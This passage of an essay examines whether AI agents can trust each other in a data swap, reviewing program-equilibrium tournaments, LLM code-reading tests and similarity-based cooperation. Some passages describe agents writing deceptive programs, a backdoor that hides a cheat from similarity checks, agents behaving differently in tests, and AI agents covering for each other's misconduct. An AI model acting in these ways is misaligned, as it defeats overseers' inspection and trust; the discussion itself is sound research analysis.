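When an agent can be copied exactly, the account also has to keep the running total of spending, since no single copy has a record of what the others have spent. If A has promised that its agent will spend at most $10,000 this month, ten copies with the same fingerprint could otherwise each spend $10,000, and all ten would have valid proofs.

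A promise never to resell data has no such gate, because A can send the data over any connection it owns. To rule out a second agent, B would need to know every computer A uses and what each one runs. Governments might want this kind of accounting for a treaty on AI, and the proposals for recording traffic in data centres are a step towards it. Razzaq reports that Anthropic's list of uses includes checks that hardware serves only approved models. But two companies that meet for one swap are unlikely to let each other inspect all their machines, and even a complete inventory would not include a laptop A bought the next day.

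## What happens when agents read each other without proof

Nobody can yet prove what a large model will do, even after proving which model is running. If two companies want to swap datasets now, their agents have to judge each other from whatever they can read. The last dispute between the three views is whether such imperfect inspection is good enough. Researchers have tested it with short programs, strategies written in English, and signals that carry only partial information about the other player.

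### Two tournaments between programs

In 2013 members of LessWrong, an online forum, held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once and had ten seconds to choose a move. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time, and the other two about half the time.

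Part of this was luck. A participant reran the tournament 100 times, and on average the original winner came third and the other two came sixth and seventh. But the two new leaders were hardly more cooperative. In the original run, one had cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperate, and the other with nobody.

The programs that did examine their opponents failed in several ways. Many of them ran the opponent's code, but one simulation of a program that chooses at random shows only one of its possible choices. The leader in the reruns waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and score nothing. One entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. Another searched the opponent's source code for particular words, and cooperated with a program that always defected because it found "quine", a term for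 a program that prints its own code. The people who wrote the complicated entries had also prepared for clever opponents, but their programs met many simple ones.

The ranking is also a poor guide to the dataset swap. Authors competed for first place, so they could gain by lowering a rival's score, whereas a company in the swap cares only about its own payoff.

A second tournament, in 2014, had more cooperation. Eleven programs played games of 100 rounds and could run each other's code but not read it. The most successful ones simulated later rounds to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. In 963 of 1,000 matches, the same three programs tied for first place after cooperating with each other throughout the final. However, repeated play can sustain cooperation without inspection. The programmer of one joint winner thought that copying the opponent's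 last move would have done about as well.

### Language models as readers of code

The people who entered these tournaments had to decide in advance how their programs would analyse an opponent. A language model can read an unfamiliar program and reason about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested 12 models on 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

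Some programs have helpful names and comments, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested two disguised versions. In one, they removed the comments and gave the strategies generic names. In the other, they used a tool to replace every name in the code with a random string. The table shows how often some of the models were right when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
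|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Scrambling the names lowered the best model's score by only about three percentage points, so the model was mostly following the program's logic. The models did worse on programs that use randomness. All 12 models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher.

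Suppose that in the swap, B's agent judges A's program correctly with probability *a*, whether the program is honest or not, and sends its file only if it judges the program honest. An honest program that always sends then earns A an average of 3*a*, while a cheating program earns 5(1 − *a*) + 1*a*, or 5 − 4*a*. Honesty earns A more once *a* is above 5/7, or about 71%, and all five models in the table exceed that threshold on the original code. The earlier threshold of one half assumed that B never turns away an honest agent.

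But nobody wrote those 239 programs to fool a reader, and changing names is a mild disguise. A dishonest programmer could hide the cheat in the logic instead. The test also leaves out the circular part of the problem, because none of the predictions depend on what the model itself will do.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds. Before each new match, an agent could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. During the match, each program received the other's current code. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and allowed a third group to mislead the opponent wherever that helped.

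The agents with permission to deceive tried hardest to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's code. By GPT-4o's classification, they were also the only agents that often wrote programs meant mainly to mislead. But they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences, and lost a moderate amount to the other two kinds of agent.

The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other between matches, using the earlier program and the record of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple programs that return cooperation for cooperation. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which successful types became more common, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could come to dominate the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting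 coins, the pure score-maximisers took over. A company that meets a stranger for a single swap has no earlier matches to learn from, so the reading test is better evidence about the swap than these results are.

### Strategies in plain English

Glass uses short English texts instead of code as strategies in the Open-Strategy Dictator Game. The first player either splits 60 units equally with the second or takes everything. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' texts and decides what the first player's strategy requires. Glass had nine strategies play each other and themselves in both roles, and scored them so that each extra unit counted for less than the one before.

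| Strategy | When it shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The other would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | The other is cooperative but not overly generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | The other would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | The other returns cooperation | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | The other seems cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Copies of the other would share among themselves | 55.6 |
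| Intelligence | The other's decisions depend on whom it meets | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

Mirror won narrowly, and the two strategies that ignore the other player's text came last. Selfish got a share only from Generous, and four strategies took everything from Generous. Cooperation sometimes failed even between conditional strategies. Cooperation coalition punishes players who are generous to cheats, while Chivalry protects them, so each took everything from the other.

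Mirror is circular in the same way as FairBot, since two copies could consistently both share or both take. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for FairBot, but the outcome for Mirror depends on how Claude interprets the text. Claude chose sharing, partly because Mirror resembles well-known strategies that begin by cooperating. If A's agent interpreted two such texts as sharing and B's agent interpreted them as taking, A would send its file and get nothing.

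Different models mostly agreed, however. When Glass repeated the 81 decisions with two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The disagreements were all over borderline cases, such as whether a strategy was too generous to cheats.

In the game, a player who shares loses only 0.68 points and gives the other 3.43. In the swap, a company loses 1 or 2 by sending a file and gains 3 or 4 by receiving one. Glass varied the payoffs and found that conditional cooperation still prevailed as long as mutual sharing gave players more than mutual taking, so the result doesn't depend on the game's high ratio of benefit to loss.

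### Knowing only how similar the other agent is

Reading a neural network is much harder than reading a page of English, because B's agent would need to take in a model that may be as large as itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that see only one number, a noisy measure of how different they are from each other. A trusted third party might supply this number, or the companies might know that they built their agents from the same code.

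In the main example, each company submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it measures between itself and the other agent is no larger than that threshold. The true difference is the gap between the two thresholds. Each agent measures this gap plus its own random noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both companies choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both agents always cooperate.

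Suppose A tries to cheat a little by lowering its threshold to 1 − *d*. This creates a gap of *d*, which both agents see:

```
A cooperates if d + noise ≤ 1 − d    probability 1 − 2d
B cooperates if d + noise ≤ 1        probability 1 − d
```

A now defects with probability 2*d*, but B's agent also defects with probability *d*. In the payoffs that Oesterheld and colleagues use, a player always gains 1 by defecting and gets G if the other player cooperates. A therefore gains 2*d* and loses G*d* on average, so cheating doesn't pay if G is at least 2. They prove that under this condition any equal pair of thresholds between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

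The swap narrowly fails the corresponding condition. Near full cooperation, A gains 2 each time it withholds from a company that sends, and loses 3 each time it sends to a company that withholds. For a small *d*, A gains about 4*d* and loses about 3*d*, so it benefits from cheating a little. With these payoffs and this noise, the highest threshold that two companies can sustain is two thirds. Each then sends two thirds of the time and averages about 2.56, less than 3 but much better than 1. If the payoff for cheating a sender were 4.5 or less instead of 5, full cooperation would be stable.

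Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. With a suitable measure of difference, agents that see only this number can sustain every outcome that agents that can read each other's full code can. But the measure may have to be artificial. The one in the proof is 0 for the exact expected partner and 1 for anyone else, which amounts to CliqueBot's rule. More natural measures allow fewer outcomes, which makes it easier to agree on one. In symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, the best equilibrium is unique and treats both players equally if the measure meets some reasonable conditions.

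Neural networks don't find these equilibria easily. When Oesterheld and colleagues started two networks with random weights and trained each in turn to do its best against the other, the networks generally ended up defecting. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

The argument works because A cannot cheat without making its agent measurably different. A company that trains its own agent might get around this with a backdoor that changes only one decision. A measure based on ordinary test questions would then show almost no difference between the dishonest agent and the honest one.

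### How much an agent has to know

Duclaux and colleagues vary the amount of information directly. Their players choose among eight known programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each program receives a list of the probabilities that its opponent is each of the eight, instead of the opponent's code. The researchers measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that this list removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Identifying one program among eight takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.5 is equivalent to one and a half questions.

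One way of spreading the probabilities gives more weight to programs that behave like the true opponent, and the other gives more weight to programs whose code looks like the opponent's. The programs also vary in how cautious they are. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it is at least 80% likely to face an opponent it would cooperate with.

Cooperation emerges abruptly as transparency increases. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it.

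| Caution | Transparency needed, behavioural information | Transparency needed, information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below these levels, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection, though some at low transparency cycled without settling. Programs must be able to identify their opponent exactly if they require certainty, but need very little information if they accept even odds.

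The original DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, but the more flexible version that works from probabilities can, because the real opponent may not be one of the programs it considered likely. The results also assume that an open problem in logic, about short consistency proofs, has the answer less favourable to cooperation. Under the other answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single level of transparency at which it begins.

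Eight programs are also very few compared with the enormous number of possible models a company could train, and B has no list of those models to assign probabilities to. Duclaux and colleagues call their programs toys and expect that extending the results to language models will require tools for interpreting neural networks. Their warning about collusion applies here too, because greater transparency could help an AI agent cover for another whose misconduct it is supposed to report.

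### When the text describes a trained model

In all these experiments, agents read the text that determined each other's moves. A program's code determined what it did, and Claude carried out each English strategy exactly as it understood the text. A trained agent has no such text. Even if A published a page saying that its agent sends its file to anyone who would do the same, the agent's weights would still determine what it did at noon.

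Such a page is just another promise. A dishonest company would publish the same page as an honest one, so B's agent could understand it fully and still not know which kind of company it faced. B needs evidence that connects the page to the other agent.

A's written instructions to its agent are a better text for B to read, because they influence what the agent does. A could show B which instructions are in use with a proof or attestation like those used for model identity. The agent might still misunderstand the instructions, or its training might have taught it to ignore them in some situations. B could also rely on an investigator's summary of how the agent behaved in tests, but Glass notes that the agent may be adjusting its behaviour to look good in those tests.

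A and B could avoid the problem by each giving an English strategy to a neutral model that controls both files, reads both strategies and acts on them, much as Claude does in Glass's game. This is the third view, with a language model as the mediator. The model could handle terms that a short escrow program can't express, such as "send if their sample looks genuine". But a company could write its strategy to manipulate the model, and both companies would have to trust the model's judgement, so the escrow is safer for a simple exchange of two files.

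If the agents keep control of the files, reading them can still help when the stakes are low and most companies are honest. An agent that can read the other's instructions, past deals and answers to test questions might well judge ordinary partners with more than the 71% accuracy that the swap requires. It may not reach that accuracy with a partner that has trained its agent to pass that particular inspection.

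### A trial with trained agents

An independent laboratory could test this by having teams train 200 agents, each with a written description of how it behaves in swaps. Half would be honest. Skilled attackers would train the other half to match their descriptions in tests but cheat in real swaps, and would earn prize money for each successful cheat. Other agents would inspect each one and decide whether to trade. Some inspectors would see only the description, while others would also get the agent's instructions, unlimited test questions, or the weights and tools for interpreting them.

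In some of the swaps, the laboratory would secretly give the inspectors a description of a different agent. If the inspectors traded as often and lost as much with the wrong descriptions as with the right ones, the descriptions would be giving them confidence but no useful information.

The inspectors' error rates would show which deals they could handle. If they accept 90% of honest agents, an honest company averages 2.7 in the original swap, so the inspectors have to catch more than 57.5% of cheats to make honesty the better choice. Catching the attackers' best agents at that rate would justify small trades without proof. If the inspectors failed even with access to the weights, companies would have good reason not to give their agents the files.
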